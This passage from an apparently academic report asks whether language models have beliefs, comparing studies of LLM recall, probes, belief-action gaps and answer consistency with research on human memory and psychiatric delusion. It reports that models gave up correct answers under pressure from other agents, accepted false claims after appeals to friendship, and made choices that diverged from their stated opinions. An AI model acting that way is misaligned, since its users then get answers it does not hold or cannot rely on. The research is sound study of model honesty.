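| Recall failure | Names Paterson from the passage, but misses at least one question even with reasoning | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
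| Encoding failure | Fails with the passage, and misses at least one question even with reasoning | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Fails with the passage, but answers all four questions after reasoning | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but did not know directly, compared with 5–20% of those it had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model reach what it has stored, although the facts it failed to encode may also be harder to work out.

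The two definitions account for part of the gap. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, and its results on different tasks were independent. It would pass at least one of the two passage tasks 99% of the time, but all four short questions only 66% of the time. That is close to GPT-5's actual result, even though all the tasks in this example are equally hard. Real results are not independent, but the example shows that requiring one pass in one case and all passes in the other can produce a large gap by itself.

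Scoring each direction separately is a fairer comparison, and some of the gap remains. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when only the two questions about the bassist counted, and 74% when only the two about the band counted. About half of its overall shortfall therefore comes from requiring success in both directions.

Rare facts show a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues interpret such failures as trouble retrieving facts that the model has stored. Storage may also be a matter of degree, with a fact seen only a few times in training stored so weakly that the model needs a whole passage to recall it. Both explanations can account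 for the gap with a single store.

Wording did not have the systematic effect that direction did. Overall success rates with encyclopedic and everyday wording did not differ significantly in any of 104 comparisons, though a model might still have answered some facts only in encyclopedic wording and others only in everyday wording.

### Supplying the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller cue than a whole passage. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often find it when they hear its first sound. Sok and colleagues therefore started the model's response with the first token of the correct answer, which might be "Bobby" for "Bobby Paterson", and let the model continue.

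They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. Supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors in English. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, and it was no lower in larger models. A random first token made the answers worse, so the improvement did not come merely from having an answer started.

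The first token also provides information about the answer, though. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still guess Paris when told that it starts with P. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and swapped the answers' first tokens, so each token was the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other. They used only questions where the right start was not among the model's likely candidates, and compared right and wrong starts that the model had given about the same probability.

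Either token usually changed the model's answer. The four models tested were more confident after the right start than after the wrong one on 60–67% of the questions. If the token only narrowed down the options, that figure should have been 50%, the level expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the models had encoded some of the answers, but probably a minority. Suppose a model always favours the right start when it has encoded the answer, and otherwise favours either start equally often. A result of 60–67% then means it had encoded between a fifth and a third of these answers. Many of the corrections made with the token may therefore have been lucky guesses.

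Sok and colleagues also checked which errors a model could correct without the token. They let it reason about each question sixteen times and counted an error as corrected if any of the answers was right. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 77% of the errors that the token had corrected, and 59% of its errors overall. The overlap again suggests encoded knowledge, but with sixteen attempts the model could also have guessed many of the answers.

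Models rarely produce the right start to an answer on their own. When Sok and colleagues had the same Llama model begin its answers with each of 36 possible characters, at least one answer was correct for two-thirds of the questions. But the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer, so choosing the answer with the highest confidence helped little.

Encoding specificity is about how well a cue matches the original learning, not how much of the answer it supplies. Tulving and Thomson's participants failed to recognise "water" even when they had the whole word in front of them. Sok and colleagues connect their results with encoding specificity because the first token helps less in Russian, where it is often a single letter, but a longer first token supplies more of the answer. The Wikipedia passage both resembles the training text and contains far more information than the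 short question. A proper test in models would need two equally informative cues that differ only in how well they match the training text.

### The reversal curse and hidden knowledge

Questions that reverse a fact come fairly close to such a test. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer what B is, which they called the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues found the same tendency in 12 of their 13 models. Models answered more reliably when a question named the band and asked for the bassist, which is the order in the Wikipedia article, than when it named the bassist and asked for the band.

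In the multiple-choice versions, this disadvantage disappeared. Nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but had trouble recalling it in one.

But the options may help in another way. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed can choose between Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Because the options name the band, the model can use the link from band to bassist, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may help for the same reason, because a model can list some Scottish bands and then consider who founded each. In GPT-5, reasoning reduced the gap between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2. These results show that models can often get round the reversal curse, but not that the link from bassist to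 band was stored all along.

Some researchers look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model has encoded but does not express. One method is to train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts which answer is correct. Probes can often identify the correct answer even when the model's own answer is wrong. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues instead measured how often a model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. They found cases where a model ranked the correct answer first but never produced it, even after a great many attempts.

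Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of this knowledge would come out in a context closer to the training text, so it isn't hidden. This affects whether the knowledge counts as belief. A fact that the model produces when given a passage can at least enter into its reasoning there. If only a probe can find a fact, the model may never use it, in which case the model encodes the fact without believing it.

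### Two stores or one?

Nearly all these results fit one store with imperfect access, but most would also fit several stores. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between the two arrangements, and they are right as long as an observer only collects answers. But the arrangements could produce different answers after somebody changes what is stored.

One test for separate copies of a belief is to correct a fact in one context and then ask about it in another. If the old answer survives there, it may come from a second copy, but it could also come from a single store, because a correction often adds a new memory without changing the old one. Participants in the warehouse experiment, for example, remembered both the paint and the message that retracted it. Under encoding specificity, people would recall the correction mainly in situations similar to the one where they learned it,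 so they could still give the old answer elsewhere. The test is more informative if people change their answer even in contexts where nothing reminds them of the correction, because they then probably don't have independent copies.

Models allow a cleaner version of this test. In Gaber and colleagues' smaller model, teaching an invented fact in English barely improved its answers in Arabic. The Arabic questions may have failed to reach the fact learned in English. Teaching the model the same fact in Arabic afterwards would test this. If the fact was already stored and only lacked a route from Arabic, the model should learn it faster than one that had never seen it in English. If it learned no faster, separate storage would be the better explanation.

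Researchers can also look for copies inside the model. Elhelo and colleagues switched off components that mattered for a fact in only one question format. These components look like separate copies, but they may have been only one of several routes to a single copy. It would be good evidence of a single store if switching off one component removed the fact from every format and left other facts alone, and of several stores if each format had its own components all the way from question to answer. Copies should also take up capacity, as they did in Howe and Wingate's models.

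Contradictions are more informative than omissions. A poor cue can explain why someone guesses or gives no answer, but it can't explain Lewis's mistake. He must have had two conflicting pieces of information, or at least reasoned from two conflicting sets of premises. One store can still contain both, with the street cueing one and the train cueing the other. His mistake therefore shows that our beliefs are not all consistent, but we could still keep them all in one store.

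As far as anyone can tell, most of the failures that Calderon and colleagues and Sok and colleagues found in models are omissions. Both groups graded answers as right or wrong, and a wrong answer may be a guess or a rival belief. Looking at the wrong answers would help tell these apart. If a model names a different bassist every time, it has probably failed to recall Paterson. If it names the same wrong bassist in every short question and reasons from that answer, yet still names Paterson when given the article, its case is much closer to Lewis's.

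## The case that some assertions are not beliefs: double bookkeeping in delusion

Even a wrong answer that never changes may not express a belief, because a person can repeat a claim with complete conviction and hardly ever act on it. The clearest examples come from psychiatry. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary, but some philosophers think many delusions are not beliefs at all.

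In 1911, the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that his patients who claimed to be kings, emperors or popes mostly did menial work, and that none who claimed to be generals ever tried to behave like one. Porcher, in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, credits Bleuler with the term "double bookkeeping" for this pattern, in which a person asserts a delusion with conviction but mostly acts as if it were false.

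Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, add two cases of their own. One patient claimed that the nurses were trying to poison him, yet gladly ate the food they served. Another said that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, then went out to buy an ice cream.

Philosophers often discuss the Capgras delusion, in which someone believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to them. They are puzzled by the patient who says his wife is missing but never searches for her. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, examined the medical records of 34 Capgras patients in London. Fourteen thought the impostor meant harm, but the records include verbal hostility in only six cases and physical violence in none. The researchers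 did not count searches, and medical records leave a lot out. Still, most of these patients seem to have tolerated the supposed impostor fairly calmly.

### Two sets of books

The psychologist Louis Sass, who revived interest in Bleuler's idea, thinks these patients keep two sets of mental books. Thoughts in the first set change with evidence and guide action, as most people's beliefs do, but thoughts in the second do neither. Porcher borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Gerrans, in which a bad headache makes someone think they have a brain tumour. They drop the idea from the first set when they remember being hit on the head at boxing practice, but nothing removes it from the second.

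Some patients describe their own lives this way. Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, compared hers to two trains on parallel tracks, one carrying her work and family and the other her psychosis. Parnas and colleagues quote a patient who said he knew perfectly well that no man was standing there talking to him, then added, "But to me it is my reality."

In interviews lasting one to four hours, 24 of 25 patients in Copenhagen with schizophrenia or a related disorder described living in two realities, one private and one shared. Eighteen thought the private one gave them access to a deeper or hidden layer of the world. Patients rarely confused the two, although the realities could collide when the illness flared up. The interviewers set out to ask about double realities and included no one in an acute state, so the pattern may be less common among patients in general.

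Sass's two books resemble two fragments of belief, but Lewis's fragments merged as soon as he noticed the contradiction. The man who talks of poison has the nurse and the plate in front of him, yet he revises nothing. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would need to explain what keeps the man's two fragments separate. A tempting conclusion is that one of the two was never a belief.

### Patients who do act

Psychiatrists repeated Bleuler's observation for decades with hardly any data. Wessely, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *Acting on delusions. I*, interviewed 83 patients soon after they were admitted to London hospitals. Sixty per cent said they had acted on their main delusion, for instance by writing to someone, hitting someone or no longer seeing their friends. For 59 patients, the researchers also questioned a relative or someone else who knew them. A panel of clinicians judged that about half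 of these patients had probably or definitely acted on their main delusion in the month before admission, and 77% on at least one delusion.

The 77% figure is probably too high for people with delusions in general. It covers the month before admission, and strange behaviour is one reason people are admitted. The panel judged that only 45% had *definitely* acted on a delusion. The patients' own reports were also unrelated to reports from people who knew them. One woman, who believed that people were using occult powers against her, denied having done anything about it, but her parents reported that she had attacked them, climbed out of a window to escape and gone to the police.

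But observers can easily miss an action based on a delusion. One man wore a green tie because he thought it would protect him from the IRA. Parnas and colleagues describe a patient who believed his tap water was toxic and stored it in "fresh air" before drinking it. They contrast him with a woman with a different disorder, who repeatedly complained to the authorities about her water. His solution was odd, but he was clearly acting on the delusion.

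Bleuler's patients who claimed to be kings and popes also seem to be a poor sample of people with delusions. Patients with grandiose delusions were less likely than others to have acted on their delusions, and Wessely and colleagues found that patients whose main delusion was about persecution were the most likely to act on it.

Some patients become violent. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, found 16 published cases of severe violence by people with these syndromes, 13 of whom had Capgras, and the most common act was homicide. The review included only violent cases, so it can't show how common violence is among these patients. *When severe violence becomes a script* notes that most people with schizophrenia and similar disorders are never violent.

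*Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression* (Zigic and Aljukic, 2025) describes an 84-year-old man who accused his wife of being someone else, demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police. When she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. Someone who really believed that a stranger had taken his wife's place might well ask for her identity card, so the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that delusions are just talk.

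### Four explanations of one patient

The man who eats the food he says is poisoned is a good test for theories of delusion because he does something he should avoid if he believes what he says, which is more than failing to act on it.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti holds that delusions are beliefs, and that patients often lack the support to act on them or, as *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions* puts it, "fail to acquire or to maintain the motivation to act". Schizophrenia can flatten emotions and make it hard to start anything. Patients may also know that acting on a delusion could get them locked up. This explains Bleuler's emperors quite well, since claiming a throne takes energy and an asylum has no court to support the claim. It doesn't explain the man who eats, because not eating takes no initiative. Nor does it explain the patient who went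 out for ice cream, since that patient had the initiative to go out.

Bortolotti can reply that we want rational beliefs to guide action, but that an attitude can be a belief without doing so. Bergamaschi Ganapini quotes this view in *Belief's Minimal Rationality* and objects that it leaves no clear way to tell beliefs from other attitudes. An idea that ignores evidence and has no effect outside its own context looks just like something the person is imagining. The definition of belief used in this report also requires more than sincere assertion.

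Gregory Currie accepts this and concludes that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. The man imagines that the nurses are poisoning him and wrongly thinks that he believes it, so he eats without fear. Imagining can lead to action too, but mostly within a game, as when a child pretending to be an elephant behaves like one until the game is over. Currie's theory fits this patient well, but it is very hard to reconcile with the man who demanded his wife's identity card. Porcher concludes that neither theory covers all delusions, which seems right.

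Andy Egan has proposed that delusions are a hybrid of belief and imagination, which he calls "bimagination". Porcher replies that a new name for the patient's state doesn't explain what caused it or why the patient interprets his experience as he does.

Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual beliefs from what he calls credences, as Levy explains in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*. Factual beliefs respond to evidence and guide behaviour wherever they are relevant. Credences, such as many religious beliefs, signal loyalty to a group, resist evidence and don't guide behaviour when it matters to get things right. If the man's delusion about poison were a credence, he could hold it and still eat. But his delusion doesn't signal loyalty to a group, since he has no fellow believers to impress, and patients often hide their psychotic experiences for years.

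Levy rejects the split. He thinks people often fail to act on a belief because it has so little content that they don't know what follows from it. Many people accept evolution but reason badly about it, for example. This may explain why a patient who says he is the pope doesn't act like it, but it doesn't explain why a patient who says his food is poisoned eats it anyway, since everyone knows not to eat poisoned food.

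Shaun Gallagher argues that a delusion belongs to a separate experienced reality, as events in a dream or a play do. Sass, in *Delusion and double book-keeping*, also draws on this idea of "multiple realities", which goes back to the philosopher Alfred Schutz. On this view, the man can mean what he says about the nurses in one reality and eat his lunch in another. This account matches what patients report better than the other theories do. But it risks fitting any behaviour, because one can say the realities were separate when a patient did nothing and collided when he acted.

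Parnas and colleagues observe that patients tend to mix up the two realities during acute psychosis and keep them apart when stable. If this is right, it suggests a testable prediction: the same patient should act on the same delusion more often when acutely ill, even if his general energy and mood have not changed. The high rates of such action that Wessely and colleagues found in newly admitted patients fit this prediction, but they did not follow anyone over time.

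The judge Daniel Paul Schreber, who spent thirteen years in asylums, believed that God was turning him into a woman to redeem the world. In a legal document, he called his delusions an "unshakeable certainty" but firmly denied that they were motives for action, because they concerned only God and the beyond. He was contesting his legal incapacity at the time, so he had good reason to deny it. But he also described standing at a mirror, stripped to the waist and wearing jewellery, and seeing a woman's breast. The delusion therefore influenced at least some of what he did, by his own account.

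It seems best to decide case by case whether a delusion is a belief. The man who broke down the door apparently believed his wife was an impostor, and the man who ate his lunch probably did not believe it was poisoned. But Parnas and colleagues describe the second man in a single sentence, and it would matter a great deal whether he ever refused a meal.

### What models say and what they choose

Researchers can compare a language model's statements with its choices far more often than psychiatrists can with a patient. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, such as whether they supported a ban on single-use plastics. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied an opinion, such as picking disposable or reusable utensils. The models then either debated moral dilemmas and safety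 questions with another model for several rounds, or read about or researched political topics, before answering the same questions again.

The table shows how often four of the models changed position.

| Model | Stated opinion, after debate | Choice, after debate | Stated opinion, after research | Choice, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
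| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 10.1% | 8.1% |

Geng and colleagues write in their summary that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated belief, but later call the two partly misaligned. The totals don't show which description is right. GPT-5's stated opinion changed in 54.7% of cases and its choice in 40.6%. Because these add up to less than 100%, the two might never have changed on the same question, or every changed choice might have come with a changed opinion. Only a question-by-question comparison can show whether a model's stated opinions predict its choices.

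Other studies do find a link between a model's beliefs and its behaviour. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more one of two competing beliefs dominated the other inside a model, the more likely the model was to take the action that matched it. In one task, the correlation was 0.73 for a Llama model and 0.44 for a Gemma model.

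Training can also produce such a link. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers gave some models a negative belief about their own competence and others a positive one. The models with the negative belief answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often, so what they had learned about themselves also affected how they behaved.

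The closest parallel in a language model to the man who eats "poison" comes from a simple maze task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a fully visible grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway. But the report and the move came from separate runs of the model, and three examples don't show how often this happens.

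Okcu and colleagues also measured the belief-action gap without relying on the model's statements. They trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position and other facts about the maze, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the value of the best move, given the beliefs the probes estimated, minus the value of the move the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

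Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its apparent beliefs but did not make those beliefs clearer. The probes located the model exactly in 34.8% of cases before it reasoned and in only 13.1% afterwards. The comparison between moves and beliefs also depends on the estimated values, which predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Part of the gap between moves and apparent beliefs may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do.

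According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the most capable models give incompatible answers to differently framed questions much less often than other models do, so this kind of contradiction may become less common as models improve.

### A switch between a character's view and reality

A model can also say something false because the question is about what somebody else believes. If a capable model is told that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, it answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) showed how some models with 7 and 14 billion parameters do this.

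They searched for a small part of the model's internal activity that controls the colour in its answer. To test a candidate, they gave the model a prompt in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and replaced that part with the same part from a prompt in which the colour is red. The model now answered "red", so this part, which they call the value slot, carries the colour. But a slot found using questions about belief had roughly 90% as much effect on answers about reality. It holds a colour without determining whether that colour belongs to Anna's belief or to the real cup.

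Something else must determine that choice, and Steele and colleagues found it at the end of the question. They copied a different part of the activity there from a prompt about someone's belief about an object of another colour, such as a green box. A model that had been about to give the cup's real colour then switched to "blue", the colour Anna believed it to be. If the copied part carried a colour, the model should have answered "green". The switch worked in every case and in the other direction as well.

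The models use separate switches for belief and reality, and neither can substitute much for the other. In one model, removing the belief switch cut correct answers about the character's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality switch cut correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%.

This looks closer to one store with different cues than to separate storage. However, the colours came from the prompt, so the experiment does not show how a model stores facts in its parameters. It also tested only answers, not actions, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the model *believes* anything about the cup.

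Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the result to paintings, dreams, films, hypothetical situations and the past. A switch the researchers trained on one of these also worked for the others. They also gave a model a rule that an object's colour determines who receives it, and could change the recipient the model inferred largely independently of the colour it reported. A model can evidently be made to report one thing and reason from another, though here that took an outside intervention.

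### Playing a part

A model asked to speak as a medieval physician may blame the plague on bad air, but in another conversation it will name the bacterium. These answers contradict each other no more than an actor's lines contradict what he says at home, since the model may only be voicing a role, or persona, that the prompt called for. Steele and colleagues' switch shows one way a model could keep a character's views separate from the facts, but they tested sentences about characters and did not ask a model to play one.

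Role-play may also account for some of the changes that Geng and colleagues measured. They told each model in a debate to take a side, though they assigned no characters, and they asked the final questions with the debate still in the context. A changed answer might therefore continue the argument rather than reflect a change of view. One could check this by telling the model that the debate is over and asking for its own assessment. If it returns to its first answer, the changed answer was probably part of the debate.

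Nobody can end a delusion that easily. Schreber kept his through thirteen years of confinement. A patient is convinced, and he has only one body, so he either eats the food or goes hungry. If he acts on the delusion, he bears the consequences in the shared world, as the 84-year-old did when his neighbours called the police, who restrained him. Voicing a false claim usually has no consequences for a model, and it isn't clear whether a belief would belong to the model or to the character.

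The better human comparison for a model playing a role may be people who don't mean what they say. Levy and his colleagues asked survey participants whether the Canadian army was secretly breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. The 104 people who agreed also endorsed far more real conspiracy theories than the other participants, which suggests that many of them were joking or playing along throughout the survey. Like the model, they made assertions without the beliefs that usually go with them.

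But role-play can't explain every contradiction in a model's answers. It is hard to think of a character who would know the bassist of Love and Money when shown an encyclopedia article but not when asked directly. The model in the maze also walked into walls, although nobody had asked it to play a character who would.

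## The case that capable models hold one belief and report it with noise

A single belief can also produce conflicting answers. A doctor who thinks a patient has about a one in four chance of kidney disease may say 20% in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, and may call the disease unlikely while ordering a test for it. Few people would conclude that she has several beliefs about the patient's risk. A language model's inconsistent answers may likewise be imperfect reports of one estimate.

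### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

This reading fits Dennett's interpretationism. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

In a comment on a blog post by pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. Geologists accept that plates exist because the best theory of geology includes them, and he argues that beliefs likewise exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them.

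But successful prediction doesn't show that a system has beliefs, since an observer can predict a clock perfectly without supposing that it believes anything. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder also points out that any behaviour looks rational if the observer can attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. Walking into a wall, for example, looks rational if the person wants a bruise. The observer therefore has to assume that the system believes roughly what a rational agent would believe in its position.

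People and models often fall short of that standard. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60%, then declines a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Anyone who only wants points should accept at any probability above one in three. But the model may be consistently cautious and accept such bets only above 70%. Its two answers then contradict each other, but an observer who knows about this caution can trace both to the same estimate.

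Single-belief accounts can explain random scatter in a model's answers and a consistent bias in how it answers one type of question. They are harder to defend if knowing one answer doesn't help predict the next.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Wilder and the economist Alex Smolin tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether one player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

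Each case came with sixteen prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, a range, or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve expressed each of four probability thresholds in three ways. For the 20% threshold, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that would win four points or lose one, and a third penalised a missed case four times as heavily as an unnecessary test. Anyone maximising their average payoff would make the same choice in all three.

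Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen answers about a case. It runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. Without further restrictions the assumption would be empty, because the digits of a single number could encode any sixteen answers. They therefore required the probability of choosing "yes" to rise with *z*, according to this formula:

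logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β · logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model chooses "yes", and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own α and β. A larger β makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper, and the model is equally likely to give either answer when logit(*z*) equals −α/β.

Take two of the prompts with a 20% threshold, and suppose that β is 2 for both. If α is 2.8 for the screening instruction, the model switches at a *z* of about 20%, as instructed. If α is only 1.7 for the bet, it switches at about 30%. The formula then gives these probabilities:

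| Degree of belief (*z*) | Screens the patient | Accepts the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 25% | 65% | 38% |
| 50% | 94% | 85% |

For a patient at 25%, this imaginary model would both recommend screening and decline the equivalent bet about 40% of the time. A reader who saw only those two answers might suspect that the model held two beliefs, although both answers came from the same number.

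To test the idea on real models, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from some of the cases. For cases they had held back, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

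The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, but this gap largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, a single numerical probability report was over 90% as informative about the other answers as all the remaining answers combined.

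Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using a different test on medical diagnosis. They asked models for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then checked whether the decision carried information beyond the probability about who was ill. If a model states a 30% probability for every patient in a large group but recommends treatment mainly for those who turn out to have the disease, it must be using information that its stated probability leaves out. They found such discrepancies, but these were small in the strongest models.

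### New framings, new domains and a second number

A formula with separate settings for every prompt might fit well just because it is flexible. Smolin and Wilder therefore used one α and one β for all the threshold prompts, and replaced logit(*z*) with logit(*z*) − logit(τ), where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They fitted this version to two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with two of the three domains.

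For the strongest models, these predictions ranked choices almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. So a model's rule for turning beliefs into choices carried over between domains. Someone who had only seen a model judge patients and Werewolf players could predict what it would do with a given estimate about an experiment, but the estimate itself still had to come from the model's other answers about that experiment.

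Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers. If a model had one estimate that it stated and another that it acted on, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is good evidence against a split between the estimate a model states and the one it acts on, at least when the decision is a written recommendation with no consequences for the model.

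It is weaker evidence for a single stored belief. Every prompt contained the whole case and told the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could estimate the probability afresh each time and then apply the threshold. A calculator gives the same product for 17 × 23 every time without having stored it. The model needs to have stored only general knowledge, such as that diabetes raises the risk of kidney disease. Two separate copies of that knowledge would produce nearly the same answers as one, because both would rank an elderly diabetic as at higher risk than a healthy student.

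Evidence from inside models is more mixed. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) found internal signals in large models that track whether a statement is true, and changing those signals reliably changed what the models did. But the signals were only moderately coherent with one another.

### Where the noise comes from

If a model had a fixed estimate and only reported it badly, its reasoning shouldn't change the estimate. Smolin and Wilder tested this with two of the models they studied, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Much of the noise therefore arises while the model is forming its estimate.

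Goldstein would say that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs. Two conversations that reach different estimates are then like two doctors who disagree, neither of whom is inconsistent. This suits a system whose context starts afresh each time, but it makes the coherence of models too easy to defend, since any contradiction between conversations becomes a disagreement between agents. Users who ask the same model twice still want to know whether they will get the same answer. In these tests, they would often get roughly the same one. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well than answers that followed the same piece did.

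### Certain answers that collapse

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found much less stability in facts that a model seemed to know perfectly. They chose 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When they showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents had all given the same wrong answer, such as Jacob Palis, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

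Random noise in reporting can't explain this fall, because the model answered correctly thirty times out of thirty before the context changed and made all its errors afterwards. Either the model revised its belief during the conversation, or it gave the other agents' answer without believing it, or the conversation led it to recall the wrong name.

Revision might even be reasonable. Suppose the model starts out 95% sure of Viana (odds of 19 to 1), and an agent is eight times as likely to say "Palis" if that answer is right as if it is wrong. Two independent agents saying "Palis" would shift the odds by a factor of 64, enough to outweigh the model's initial confidence. An interpretationist could then say that the model held a single belief and revised it rationally. However, agents that run on similar models are hardly independent. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* also found that models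 update close to the way probability theory requires when evidence is presented in some ways, but follow a learned rule of thumb when it is presented in others.

Some of the interference contained no evidence about the answer. In one version, the other agents discussed only true facts about a different person, as if they had talked about Leibniz before a question about Newton. This also lowered accuracy, especially for facts that the model knew in isolation.

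Xu and colleagues measured that isolation by asking roughly eight questions about neighbouring facts for each main fact. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions. If a model always gets the main question right but answers two neighbouring questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. A high score is supposed to show that a fact belongs to a coherent body of knowledge.

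The main experiments used milder interference and four open models with about 30 billion parameters, and accuracy fell much less than in the first test. Of the facts that Qwen3-30B had answered with perfect consistency, the experiments compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest. With one interfering item from other agents, the model still answered 82% of the high-scoring group and 71% of the low-scoring group correctly. Asking it to reconsider raised these figures to 90% and 84%, so many of the wrong answers were easy to reverse. The high-scoring facts were also more popular and less difficult, and a fact that appears more often in the training text may be more robust for that reason alone.

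Training can make a model's answers less sensitive to context. Xu and colleagues taught another model, Qwen2.5-32B, a hundred facts that it had got wrong. After training on reworded questions and answers, it got 92.4% right when asked directly but only 30.9% on average under pressure. They then trained it further to give the same answers when other text, related or unrelated, came before the question. This raised its score under pressure to 60.6%, but its score when asked directly was 93.0%, almost the same as before, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the improvement.

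Friendly persuasion can also lead models to accept false claims. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged sixteen models on five well-established propositions without offering any evidence against them. In some conversations, models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models resisted for longer, but none of the propositions held up in every conversation. Sokol and colleagues looked for conversations that would produce such failures and did not measure how often they occur, so their results show only that the failures are possible. Friendship is no evidence about Spanish geography, so a model that gives in is either revising its belief irrationally or saying something it doesn't believe.

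### Why the results differ

The models Smolin and Wilder tested had to judge an uncertain event with all the relevant details in the prompt, while those Xu and colleagues tested had to recall a name from their parameters. Recall can fail even without misleading context, as models' trouble with short questions about Wikipedia facts shows, whereas a model judging a patient can use the profile each time.

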